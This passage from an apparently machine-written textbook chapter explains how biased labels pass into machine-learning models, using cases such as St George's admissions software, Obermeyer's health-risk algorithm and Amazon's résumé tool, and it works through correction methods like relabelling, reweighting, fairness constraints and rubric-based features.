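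The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and a non-European name could add 15 points, while being a woman added 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this in 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes asking the administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, so the man would have received an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference in this paired test equals the two penalties added together.

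He and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or race. It later offered places to three people it had rejected.

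The program's close match with the panel helped persuade the school to adopt it, but the match was not evidence that the program was fair. The selectors had discriminated too, so a program without the penalties would probably have matched their gradings less well and scored worse on Franglen's test. Internal reviewers noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make little difference. The rules' origin should have worried the reviewers, because nobody had checked whether the past admissions were fair.

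Copying past decisions can at least remove random inconsistency, since a program applies the same rule every time. At St George's it also left a record of the selectors' prejudice. IEEE Spectrum points out that the commission had concrete evidence because the penalties were written into the program. Other London schools may have been worse without leaving such a record. The editorial reports that 12 percent of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. A developer can't expect to find an explicit 15-point penalty in a modern model with millions of parameters, but she can still change the name on an application and see whether the score changes.

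### Predicting who succeeds

A firm could train a model on how well its employees performed instead of on whom its managers hired. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove that the managers' prejudice against a group can then lead the model to favor that group.

In a hypothetical example, 300 men and 300 women with identical CVs apply for a job. Each group contains 100 people with a 90 percent chance of succeeding, 100 with a 70 percent chance and 100 with a 40 percent chance. Managers can tell the three types apart at interview, but nobody records the type. They hire the men with a 90 or 70 percent chance, but only the women with a 90 percent chance. The firm's file contains each applicant's gender, CV and hiring decision, and whether each person it hired succeeded.

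| What the model predicts | Applicants it learns from | Men's score | Women's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Only those hired | 80% | 90% |
| Being hired | All | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and succeeding | All | 53% | 30% |
| *True chance of success* | | *67%* | *67%* |

The first row follows from a simple identity:

predicted success = average success of everyone with this CV + how far the hired ones exceed that average

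For men this is 67 + 13 = 80 percent, and for women it is 67 + 23 = 90 percent. The women had to meet a higher standard, so those who passed were better than the men who passed. The model's data don't show why they were better, so the model rates every woman with the same CV more highly.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Their first theorem, applied to hiring, states that as managers become more prejudiced against a group, the group's predicted success rises or stays the same. If the managers had held women to the men's standard, the women would have scored 80 percent. The second theorem covers a model that predicts the hiring decision, where prejudice has the expected effect. Fewer women meet the higher standard, so their score falls from 67 to 33 percent. The same happens if a developer fills the gaps in the file by counting everyone the firm rejected as a failure, as in the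 table's third row.

The first theorem compares more prejudiced managers with less prejudiced ones, so it doesn't guarantee that women score higher than men. If the women with this CV had a lower average chance of success, the managers' prejudice would raise the women's score, but it might still be lower than the men's.

A reversed bias is still a bias. If the firm hired everyone with a score above 85 percent, it would hire all of the women and none of the men, although the two groups are equally good. It would expect 90 percent of its new employees to succeed, but only 67 percent would. The effect can also hurt a group that past managers tried to help. If those managers had hired all 300 women, the women's score would have been 67 percent, compared with 80 percent for the men.

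Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped pedestrians more than 4 million times between 2008 and 2013 and searched over 350,000 of them. Prejudiced officers search more people from the group they are prejudiced against, so the data contain more labels for that group. Rambachan and Roth deleted some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice against Black pedestrians, and withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether officers would search someone placed more of them there. Because the prejudice was simulated, the results confirm the theorems on realistic records but can't show how real officers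 behaved.

*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares two models for a firm screening applicants from a disadvantaged group, such as women. One model predicts success on the job, and the other predicts the firm's old hiring decisions. The firm earns more by predicting success if past prejudice was below a certain level, and more by predicting the old decisions if it was above that level. A likely reason is that very prejudiced managers hire only exceptional women, so a model of those women's success badly overrates the rest. But Jin's result concerns profit, and a firm can avoid bad hires by rejecting almost every woman, including many who would have done well.

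### What the reversal depends on

The example has three features that a real file may lack:

1. **Selective labels.** The outcome is on record only for people whom a decision-maker chose. If the firm knew how all 600 applicants would have done, both groups would score 67 percent.
2. **Unrecorded information.** The managers knew something useful that the file doesn't contain. If it recorded each applicant's type, the model would give men and women of the first type the same 90 percent.
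3. **An outcome measured without bias.** The firm recorded success by the same standard for men and women.

The result also depends on the prejudice taking the form of a higher bar. If the managers had ignored their interviews with women and hired 100 women at random, 67 percent of them would have succeeded. The model would then have scored women below men, even though the firm hired as many women as before. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that their result may not hold when discrimination comes from stereotypes or from judging one group less accurately than another.

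Without gender as a feature, every applicant in the example would have the same CV and the same score, (90 + 70 + 90) ÷ 3 = 83 percent. Rambachan and Roth show that when applicants' other features differ, deleting the group column can widen or narrow the gap.

The third condition is the most likely to fail, because the people who judge success often resemble the people who did the hiring. Suppose the managers in the example also decide who has succeeded. If they overlook one in nine of the women's successes, the women's recorded success rate falls from 90 to 80 percent and the reversal disappears. If they overlook one in five, the rate falls to 72 percent and the model favours men. That gap is still much smaller than the one in the hiring decisions, so a somewhat biased outcome can be a better label than a very biased decision.

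Performance reviews are a risky label because a supervisor writes them, but other labels can be worse. At the company Castilla studied, the raises showed bias and the ratings showed no sign of it, so a developer there would have done better to train on the ratings. The opposite could be true at another company, and a developer would have to test both.

Counts can also violate the third condition. If managers give women the less promising customers, the reversal can fail even if the firm records every sale correctly.

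Grades earned after admission have similar problems. A college that doesn't want its model to copy its selectors' decisions might train it to predict applicants' first-year grades instead. But the lecturers who award those grades may share the selectors' prejudices. A college that marks some exams anonymously, as Stockholm University does, would do better to use only the results of those exams, though it would still have results only for the students it admitted.

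### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Selective labels also make it hard to check a finished model, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that, for three common fairness measures, a perfect result among accepted applicants does not guarantee fairness among all applicants.

One of these measures is equality of opportunity, which requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of acceptance. In the hiring example, 200 men and 200 women would have succeeded. The managers hired 160 of those men and 90 of those women, or 80 percent and 45 percent. But a developer who looks only at the people the firm hired will find that it accepted 100 percent of the successful people in both groups, a result that would make any firm look perfectly fair.

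She could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but its errors then become part of the result. If she wants to compare the share of women who would succeed with the share of men, Valdrighi and colleagues' formula is:

apparent gap = real gap + (share of women rejected × error for rejected women) − (share of men rejected × error for rejected men)

The firm rejected two-thirds of the women and a third of the men. A model trained on the people the firm hired gives the rejected women a 90 percent chance of success, when the true figure is 55, and the rejected men 80 percent, when the true figure is 40. These errors of 35 and 40 points average out to 23.3 points across all the women and 13.3 across all the men. The model therefore shows a gap of 10 points in the women's favour, when the true gap is zero.

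Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this error by giving more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones, and by designing the system to try out a wider range of applicants as it learns. In simulations based partly on real data, their method was about as fair and accurate as a system that knew every outcome.

However, they assume that once the recorded features and the group are known, the decision adds no information about the outcome. This is reasonable if software made the earlier decisions from those same features, but false if managers relied on an interview that nobody wrote up. In the hiring example, all the applicants have the same CV, so we can't tell which of the people hired resemble the people rejected, and reweighting changes nothing.

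A lottery avoids this problem. Suppose the firm also hires a random tenth of the applicants it would have rejected, 20 women and 10 men. On average, 11 of these women and 4 of these men will succeed. Each represents ten rejected applicants, so the firm can estimate that 90 + 110 = 200 of the women and 160 + 40 = 200 of the men would have succeeded. That gives the correct 67 percent for both groups, although estimates from so few people would be rough.

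The employer has to decide whether the knowledge is worth hiring 15 employees who fail. A college with a few spare places could run a lottery more easily than a hospital that is hiring surgeons, but the college would also have to explain to other applicants why chance had played a part.

Earlier research had concluded that a system that learns from its own decisions must give everyone some chance of acceptance. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) added a way to use the application forms of rejected students, which a college has even though it never sees those students' grades. In the paper's tests, this made the system's decisions fairer and more stable from one round of learning to the next. The method also addresses bias in the grades, but only by adopting the "we're all equal" worldview about students' potential, which developers who use the method must be willing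 to defend.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

The best-documented case of a developer replacing a label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to pick patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra help from nurses and doctors. The construct is a patient's need for care, but one widely used product predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year. Its features came from insurance claims and did not include race.

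*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted the cost of care about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, care later cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

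At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. The bills were correct, but they were a poor proxy for need, so a model that predicted them accurately would underestimate Black patients' needs.

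The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of features, changing only the label. For each model they looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
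| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those the model ranked as highest risk. The model became worse at finding patients with high costs and better at finding sick ones, so the change suits a programme meant to treat illness but not one meant to save money.

The study's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the proportion of Black patients above the threshold, come from a different calculation. The researchers kept replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The 46.5 percent figure is therefore the proportion if the whole gap in health were removed, which none of the new labels achieved.

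The product's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the features or the training method. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected much less of the bias than changing what the model predicted would have. Of the patients who actually joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9 percent. An employer who plans to have managers check a biased model's suggestions should not assume that the managers will do better than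 these doctors.

The new label misses chronic conditions that nobody has diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often have more undiagnosed illness. If Black patients have more of it, counting conditions still underrates their needs, and the 84 percent describes only the bias in diagnosed illness. Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which don't depend on a doctor's opinion. These confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but the records contain results only for patients who came in to be tested.

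The findings drew the attention of New York's financial services and health departments, which sent a letter about Optum's product in 2019, according to *Incident 124*, an entry in the AI Incident Database. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* later returned to the same case to examine the choice of features, which matters most to a developer who has to keep a biased label.

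*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a tool for comparing possible labels. It identified the less biased ones from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. A developer could use such a tool before paying to collect a new label for everyone, but it can only choose among the labels the developer thought of.

Schools can replace labels too, and a small number of good labels can be more useful than a large number of biased ones. Suppose the teachers in the invented school, whose marks were biased by 6 points, had marked 50,000 essays, half from each group. If marks within each group have a standard deviation of 12, chance will typically shift the gap between the groups by only about 0.1 points, but the gap will still be 6 points too large because of the bias. With 500 blind-marked essays, chance will typically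 shift the gap by about 1 point, and there will be no other error if the blind markers treat both groups alike. However, a model may need more than 500 examples to learn to judge details of style and argument.

### Choosing a label

A developer can start with the model's purpose. If it is to predict what people will decide or pay, the past decision is the right label, even if it was unfair. A finance department forecasting next year's wage bill needs the salaries the firm really pays, and a forecast based on fair salaries would be wrong. But using the same model to decide what a new employee should earn can repeat the unfairness in past salaries.

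For a model that will influence how people are treated, she can look for a later outcome and ask three things about it:

- Who judged it? A count or an anonymous exam is safer than a review by the manager who made the original decision.
- Whose outcomes are missing? If the file covers only the people someone chose, the model may overrate a group that faced a higher bar.
- Did everyone have the same chance to do well? If not, the outcome partly measures how the employer or college treated them.

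If no outcome passes, she can measure the construct more directly, at least for a sample. This costs more, and people have to agree on what they are measuring. If even a sample is impossible, she can keep the biased label and try methods that correct for it, or decide not to build the model.

Where several labels seem reasonable, a developer can train a model on each, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and compare whom the models select. If they select nearly the same people, the label that is cheapest to collect will do. If one model selects twice as many people from some group as another does, somebody has to explain the difference before either is put into use. Predictive accuracy won't show which label to choose, because each model will tend to do best on the label it was trained to predict.

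A firm that wants software to suggest starting salaries could train it to predict the firm's past offers, but those reflect who bargained hard and who had been underpaid elsewhere. Performance reviews exist only for the people the firm hired, and they describe how well someone works, not how much the job is worth. Job evaluation points come closer to the value of the work if the evaluation committee chose defensible weights, and the firm can add a fixed amount for each year of relevant experience. Once it has agreed on the points and the amounts, though, it can use them as a pay scale and may no longer need a model.

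## Correcting for bias when the labels cannot be replaced

A developer who has to keep biased labels can try to correct them by calculation. This is easiest when she knows how large the bias is. If blind marking of a sample shows that teachers underrated group B's essays by an average of 6 points relative to group A's, she can add 6 points to all of group B's marks before training. That works if the teachers took the same amount off every essay. If they took nothing off weak essays and 12 points off strong ones, she would overrate the weak essays and leave the strong ones 6 points too low.

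Without a blind sample, she has to replace the missing measurement with an assumption about how the bias entered the file. Researchers have proposed several corrections, mostly for yes-or-no decisions, that rely on different assumptions.

### Relabelling borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, change some of the recorded decisions before training. For a file of hiring decisions that favour men, their procedure has four steps:

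1. Train a first model on the recorded decisions and use it to score each applicant's chance of getting the job.
2. Calculate how many labels to change in each group: gap in hiring rates × number of women × number of men ÷ number of applicants.
3. Relabel that many rejected women as hired, starting with the highest scores, and the same number of hired men as rejected, starting with the lowest.
4. Train the final model on the altered file.

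In their example, an employer hired four of five men and two of five women. The gap is 40 percentage points, so the number of labels to change in each group is 0.4 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1. The method relabels the rejected woman with the highest score (40 percent) as hired and the hired man with the lowest score (69 percent) as rejected. Each group then has three hires in the data.

The method assumes that men and women were equally likely to deserve a job and that prejudice decided only the close cases. The assumption about close cases is doubtful because the first model learned to score applicants from the same prejudiced decisions. Applicants whom the employer treated especially badly therefore get low scores and stay rejected.

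In the example, the employer had hired five of the six native applicants and one of the four non-native ones. The correction relabels a native woman as hired and a non-native man as rejected, so the corrected file shows the employer hiring every native applicant and nobody else. Closing the gap between men and women has widened the gap between native and non-native applicants from 58 percentage points to 100. Kamiran and Calders list combinations of sensitive characteristics as a problem for later work.

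In a small file, rounding can also reverse the gap between groups. The online textbook chapter *Pre-processing Algorithms* works through a file in which five of six citizens and one of four noncitizens got a favourable decision. The formula gives 1.4 labels to change in each group, which the method rounds up to 2. After the change, three of the six citizens and three of the four noncitizens have a favourable decision.

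The first assumption fails whenever the groups really differ. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer that refuses drivers with several past accidents. If more men than women have had several accidents, the insurer will refuse more men, which Kamiran and Calders consider acceptable. Their method would remove the difference anyway. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders therefore try to remove only the part of a gap that acceptable factors, such as education, don't explain. A developer who follows them has to decide which factors are acceptable, the question that divided the economists in the Harvard case.

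Kamiran and Calders also tested a variant that duplicates or deletes borderline cases instead of relabelling them. On American census records, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, it cut the gap between men's and women's predictions from 16.5 to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1 to 84.3 percent. They measured accuracy against the original labels, which they concede is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. In that case, some of the lost accuracy comes from predictions that no longer reproduce the bias in the labels.

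### Giving some examples more weight

A developer can keep the labels and give some more weight than others. In the hiring example, Kamiran and Calders' formula gives each hired woman a weight of 1.5 and each rejected woman 0.67, while hired men get 0.75 and rejected men 2. Both groups then have a weighted total of three hires and two rejections.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, worked out when weights can recover the labels that unbiased judges would have given. They assume that the judges were trying to be accurate. The recorded labels are then as close to the true ones as the judges' bias allows, by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If the true acceptance rates are equal, this leads to a simple rule:

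true odds of acceptance = recorded odds × a constant for the group

The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Since nobody knows the constant, the developer finds it by trial and error. She trains a model and checks whether it accepts women less often than applicants in general. If it does, she gives accepted women more weight and rejected women less, then trains again, repeating this until the rates match.

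Suppose a college has equal numbers of strong, average and weak female applicants, and half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants deserve a place. The table shows two ways selectors could have been unfair to the women, and how reweighting affects the result in each case.

| Female applicants | Deserve a place | Accepted if bias cuts the odds to a quarter | After reweighting | Accepted if selectors refuse half of the deserving | After reweighting |
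|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% | 69% |
| Average | 50% | 20% | 50% | 25% | 53% |
| Weak | 20% | 6% | 20% | 10% | 27% |

In the first case, the bias has the form that Jiang and Nachum assume, and counting each accepted woman four times as heavily as each rejected one restores the right answer at every level. In the second case, no single weight works at every level. A weight of 3.4 makes the women's average equal to the men's but leaves strong women underrated and weak ones overrated. The developer sees equal acceptance rates in both cases, so she can't tell from them which case she is in.

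In one test, Jiang and Nachum took images of handwritten digits and changed a random fifth of the training labels to "2". An ordinary model trained on these labels recognised 88.2 percent of new digits. A model trained with their reweighting method recognised 96.2 percent, close to the 97.9 percent of a model trained on correct labels. But they had given the method the true share of 2s, which was a tenth. A developer with hiring records doesn't have the equivalent figure, which would be the share of women who deserved a job.

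She can sometimes rule out the assumption that the groups had equal rates. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives a test of whether biased labelling of two groups with equal rates could have produced a given dataset, and finds that one of its example datasets probably did not arise that way. A dataset that passes the test could still have come from groups with different rates.

Reweighting has a practical advantage over relabelling because it leaves the recorded labels unchanged. Jiang and Nachum point out that the law may treat changed labels as falsified data.

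### Fairness constraints

A fairness constraint is a condition a model must meet while it learns, such as giving qualified people in every group the same chance of acceptance (equal opportunity). Constraints usually make a model less accurate on the data it learns from. But Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when the data are biased, a constraint can bring the model's predictions closer to the truth.

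Suppose that group B makes up a quarter of a college's applicants, and that even the best possible admission rule is wrong about a fifth of the applicants in each group. Among 100 members of group B whom this rule would accept, 80 are qualified. If the selectors wrongly marked 60 percent of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified, only 32 of the 100 are labeled qualified. A model trained to match the labels will therefore reject all 100.

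Under equal opportunity, a model that uses that strategy and rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A, where the labels are right. Group A has 300 such applicants for every 100 in group B. Rejecting all of them avoids 68 − 32 = 36 errors in group B but adds 240 − 60 = 180 in group A, so the model makes fewer errors by keeping the right rule for both groups.

Blum and Stangl's general condition for this kind of bias is:

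(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the applicants, η is the error rate of the best possible rule, and ν is the share of group B's qualified members whom the selectors marked as unqualified. In the example, the left side is 0.45 − 0.09 = 0.36, so the constraint works. If group B makes up no more than a quarter of the applicants and the best rule errs on fewer than a third of people, the condition holds unless the selectors marked every qualified member of group B as unqualified.

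Equalized odds, a stricter constraint, also requires the model to accept the same share of unqualified people from each group. It fails here because the file labels qualified people as unqualified if selectors marked them down, so the best model appears to accept too many unqualified members of group B.

Blum and Stangl also show that simple reweighting can fail when two biases occur together. Suppose group B has 400 members, 100 of them qualified. If 200 of the unqualified members are missing from the file and selectors mark down half of the qualified ones, the file lists 50 of the remaining 200 people as qualified. This matches the true rate of one in four, so a developer who compares it with group A's rate will see nothing to correct. Equal opportunity can still recover the best rule, under a similar condition.

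The proof relies on strong assumptions, including unlimited data, equally qualified groups, a best rule that is equally accurate for both, and selectors who overlooked qualified members of group B at random. Suppose instead that the selectors overlooked mainly the borderline ones. Of 100 qualified women, the best rule accepts 80, and the selectors failed to recognise the other 20. The file records only those 80 as qualified, so the best rule appears to accept all the qualified women but only 80 percent of the qualified men. To satisfy the constraint, a model may reject some women who deserve a place.

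*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the guarantee to many more kinds of data, but only where the best rule is already fair and robust. However, Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identified cases where constraints meant to increase fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that outline objects in pictures, found that three general-purpose fairness methods gave little or no improvement on a set of face images with biased labels.

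Corrections work better when the developer knows how the bias arose. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used records of students whose exam results were known, together with judgements from people whom researchers had primed to be biased against boys. A model that included the probability of a biased judgement predicted the true results better than general-purpose methods did. The researchers assumed they knew this probability, but a developer with an old mark book would have to estimate it, for example by having some scripts marked again.

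### Why more labels can make the bias worse

If a correction doesn't work, a developer might buy more labels, especially for the group that her model seems to treat worst. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested this with the same census income records. About a third of the men but a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. The researchers treated income as a biased measure of what people deserved to earn. To simulate the true labels, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from "low" to "high" until both groups had the same share of high labels.

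They started with ten labelled people and used an algorithm to choose whose label to collect next, up to 200. The algorithm was designed to pick people whose labels would improve both the model's accuracy and its fairness. As data came in, the difference in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured by the recorded labels but grew when measured by the simulated true labels.

The algorithm misidentified the group that needed help. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is correct for 90 percent of them according to the records, but for only 67 percent according to the simulated true labels. Women therefore appear to be well served in the records, and a fairness criterion that relies on those records favors improving predictions for men. With more labels, the model can estimate the judges' prejudice more precisely than it could from the first ten.

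Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with real judgements. About ten people had judged whether each of 1,471 Twitter posts was offensive, and for each post the researchers kept the label from the person most biased against African American English. As they added these labels, the model's accuracy on the two dialects seemed to converge, but measured against more careful labels, the model was getting worse at judging African American English relative to other posts. The researchers deliberately chose an extreme set of judges, and a mixed group would probably do less harm.

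These results don't contradict Blum and Stangl's proof. Li and colleagues changed the women's labels at random, so no one could tell from the rest of the file which women deserved a high income. Even the best rule would make more errors about women than about men, and the proof assumes this doesn't happen. The samples were also small, and the fairness criterion guided which labels to collect instead of constraining the model directly. A developer relying on a constraint needs outside evidence, such as blind marks, that the judges' errors resemble those the proof assumes.

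### Adding a known bias to admission scores

Researchers can rarely measure how much bias a model inherits, because they don't know how much was in the labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They used 1,112 applications for 2025–26 to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most applicants received between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as correct. They then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by about b points, with some random variation, and trained models on the altered scores.

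The applications included essays, letters, résumés and transcripts. To give such documents to a model, people often convert them into embeddings, long lists of numbers that another model produces so that similar texts get similar numbers. Nobody chooses what each number means. The researchers used about 1,000 numbers per applicant and left out the gender field.

To measure the bias, they ran a paired test on the model. Software rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a fraternity. The model's bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions. If the bias in the labels depends only on gender, then:

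model's bias = bias with unaltered scores + 2b × change in apparent gender

The last term is how much more likely the male version is to look like a man's application than the female version is. It would be 0 if the embeddings contained no trace of gender and 1 if they always revealed it. The researchers estimated it at 0.91. With unaltered scores, the bias was −0.64 ± 0.56, slightly in women's favour. At b = 1, the model's bias is 2 × 0.91 − 0.64 = 1.18, or about 1.2 points in men's favour.

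The same rule applied to the invented firm that deleted its gender column, but here the remaining features reveal gender almost perfectly. If the programme admitted the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predicted scores, the share of women would fall as b rose, to nearly zero at b = 2.5.

### Hiding gender from the model

Isley and colleagues compared several ways of breaking this link. One is redaction, which replaces names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they" before the documents become embeddings. A model that uses redacted documents passes the paired test automatically, because the male and female versions of an application become identical.

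Information about gender may still remain. To check, the researchers trained models to guess each applicant's gender and measured their success by AUC (area under the curve). Here, AUC is the chance that the model correctly tells which is which when given one randomly chosen woman and one randomly chosen man. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and a perfect model would score 100.

| What the model sees | AUC for guessing gender |
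|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original documents | 99.6% |
| Embeddings of the redacted documents | 81.3% |
| Rubric items | 61.7% |

A model trained on redacted documents can still mark women down through whatever produces the 81 percent, such as differences in the experiences applicants describe. The paired test misses this because it changes only the explicit cues, so a model that scores zero may still have inherited bias.

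Another approach adjusts the embeddings so that none of their numbers is correlated with gender. If this removed every trace of gender, the programme would have to admit men and women at the same rate, even if one group was better qualified. In the experiment, this method selected applicants with lower original scores than those the rubric selected, and it still showed a moderate bias in the paired test.

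A developer can also score both the male and the female version of each application and take the average. This guarantees a paired-test result of zero too, but it selected far fewer women than the rubric did, and a much weaker class. After adjusting for the rubric items, Isley and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's original scores, so the officers don't seem to have favoured women. The −0.64 more probably arose because female applicants had strengths that the embeddings failed to capture, and the model used gender as a rough stand-in for them. Averaging removed the stand-in without supplying the missing information, so it underrated those women.

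### Restricting the model to a rubric

All these methods start with everything in the file and try to remove gender. Isley and colleagues' own proposal is to use a rubric that limits the model to information that ought to count. A rubric had also seemed to help Quinn's teachers ignore the name in a child's story.

The researchers observed admissions officers at work, studied their scoring guide and listed 396 items to look for in each application. Of these, 335 came from transcripts (grades in calculus or microeconomics, for example), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model extracted the items from each application, and a simple statistical model learned to predict the altered scores from these items and a few other facts, such as test results.

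The rubric model showed almost no bias in the paired test at any level of b. It also selected the class with the most even gender balance and the highest original scores. When the researchers added the embeddings to the rubric, the model predicted the altered scores better but the original scores worse, because the extra information mainly helped it reproduce the bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* had shown in theory that leaving out features can make a model more accurate about the truth when its labels are biased, and this result confirms it in practice.

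The experiment favours the rubric in one respect. The "true" scores are human judgements, as the researchers acknowledge, and the officers made them with the same guide that supplied the rubric, so the rubric should predict them well even if the guide is unfair. To address this, Isley and colleagues repeated the analysis with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses, which they consider much less open to bias. The rubric model again selected better students than the embedding model. But grades exist only for people who enrolled, so this check has the problem of selective labels.

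A rubric also can't repair unfair weights on legitimate criteria. If selectors undervalue public service because women do more of it, a model trained on their scores will undervalue it too, even though public service belongs in the rubric. The researchers tested a version of this by adding points for applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and taking points from everyone else. The rubric model still passed the paired test. But as the advantage grew, the original scores of the applicants it selected fell, eventually below those of the embedding model's choices.

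Salary records are especially prone to this problem because a rubric for setting pay would almost certainly include job level, which may reflect the managers' own bias. The developer would have to replace the level with a description of what each job requires.

The rubric also took a great deal of the officers' time, and the study covers only one programme and simple forms of added bias. A few items the language model extracted from essays, letters and résumés changed detectably when only the applicant's apparent gender was changed, so the extraction needs to be tested separately for bias. By design, a rubric also prevents a college from considering group membership even when there is a good reason to.

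### Amazon's résumé tool

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". People usually attribute the lower scores to bias in the company's past hiring, which is the inheritance argument.

Isley and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the labels could have been fair. They prove that, for a simple weighted-sum model, the bias in a paired test is:

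model's bias = sum over all features of (change in the feature when gender changes × weight the model gives it)

This formula applies even when the labels are unbiased. Suppose, for illustration, that experience with a certain programming language made people better at the job, that it was more common among male applicants, and that the tool didn't record it. The word "women's" would then help predict who lacked the experience, so even a model trained on fair ratings would give it a negative weight. A woman whose application included the word would lose points for it even if she had the experience. The same mechanism probably produced the small bias towards women in the admissions model before the researchers altered any scores.

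We can't tell from the public facts about Amazon's tool which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. But a developer who finds a similar penalty in her own model needs to know the cause, because the remedies differ. If the model lacks relevant facts, adding them should shrink the penalty. In the admissions study, the bias towards women almost disappeared once the model had fuller information about past academic performance. If the penalty remains after she has added every relevant fact she can find, biased labels become the more likely cause, and better features alone won't remove it.

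## Judging a model when the answer key is itself biased

Developers usually test a model on records they kept out of its training, and the test score is the share of its predictions that match the recorded labels. This can show whether the model has memorised its training examples, but it doesn't protect against label bias, because the same people produced the training and test labels.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a college, and 50 in each group are qualified. The college recorded all 50 in group A as qualified, but only 30 of the 50 in group B. One model copies the college's records exactly, and another accepts every qualified person and nobody else.

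| | Copies the records | Finds every qualified person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured against the records | 100% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Apparent errors in group B's favour | 0 | 20 |
| Qualified members of group B it really misses | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The copying model misses 40 percent of group B's qualified applicants, but it scores perfectly for both groups when a developer tests it against the records. The other model makes no mistakes, but the same test shows 20 errors, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the wrong one. A fairness test that uses the same records will also mislead her. For example, the accurate model fails equalized odds because it accepts 20 of the 70 people recorded as unqualified in group B and none of those in group A.

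The developer can measure acceptance rates without using the answer key. The copying model accepts 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. But she can't tell whether that difference is a fault unless she knows how many people in each group are qualified, and the records are wrong about that.

### When the measured gap shrinks and the true gap grows

In May 2026, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* reported a case in which a fairness measurement moved in the wrong direction. The researchers trained models to draw outlines on photographs of faces. They shrank the recorded outlines on a chosen share of the women's photographs and left the men's unchanged. They then measured how well the models' outlines overlapped with the altered outlines, as a developer would have to do, and with the originals.

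| Share of women's outlines altered | Measured gap between men and women | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

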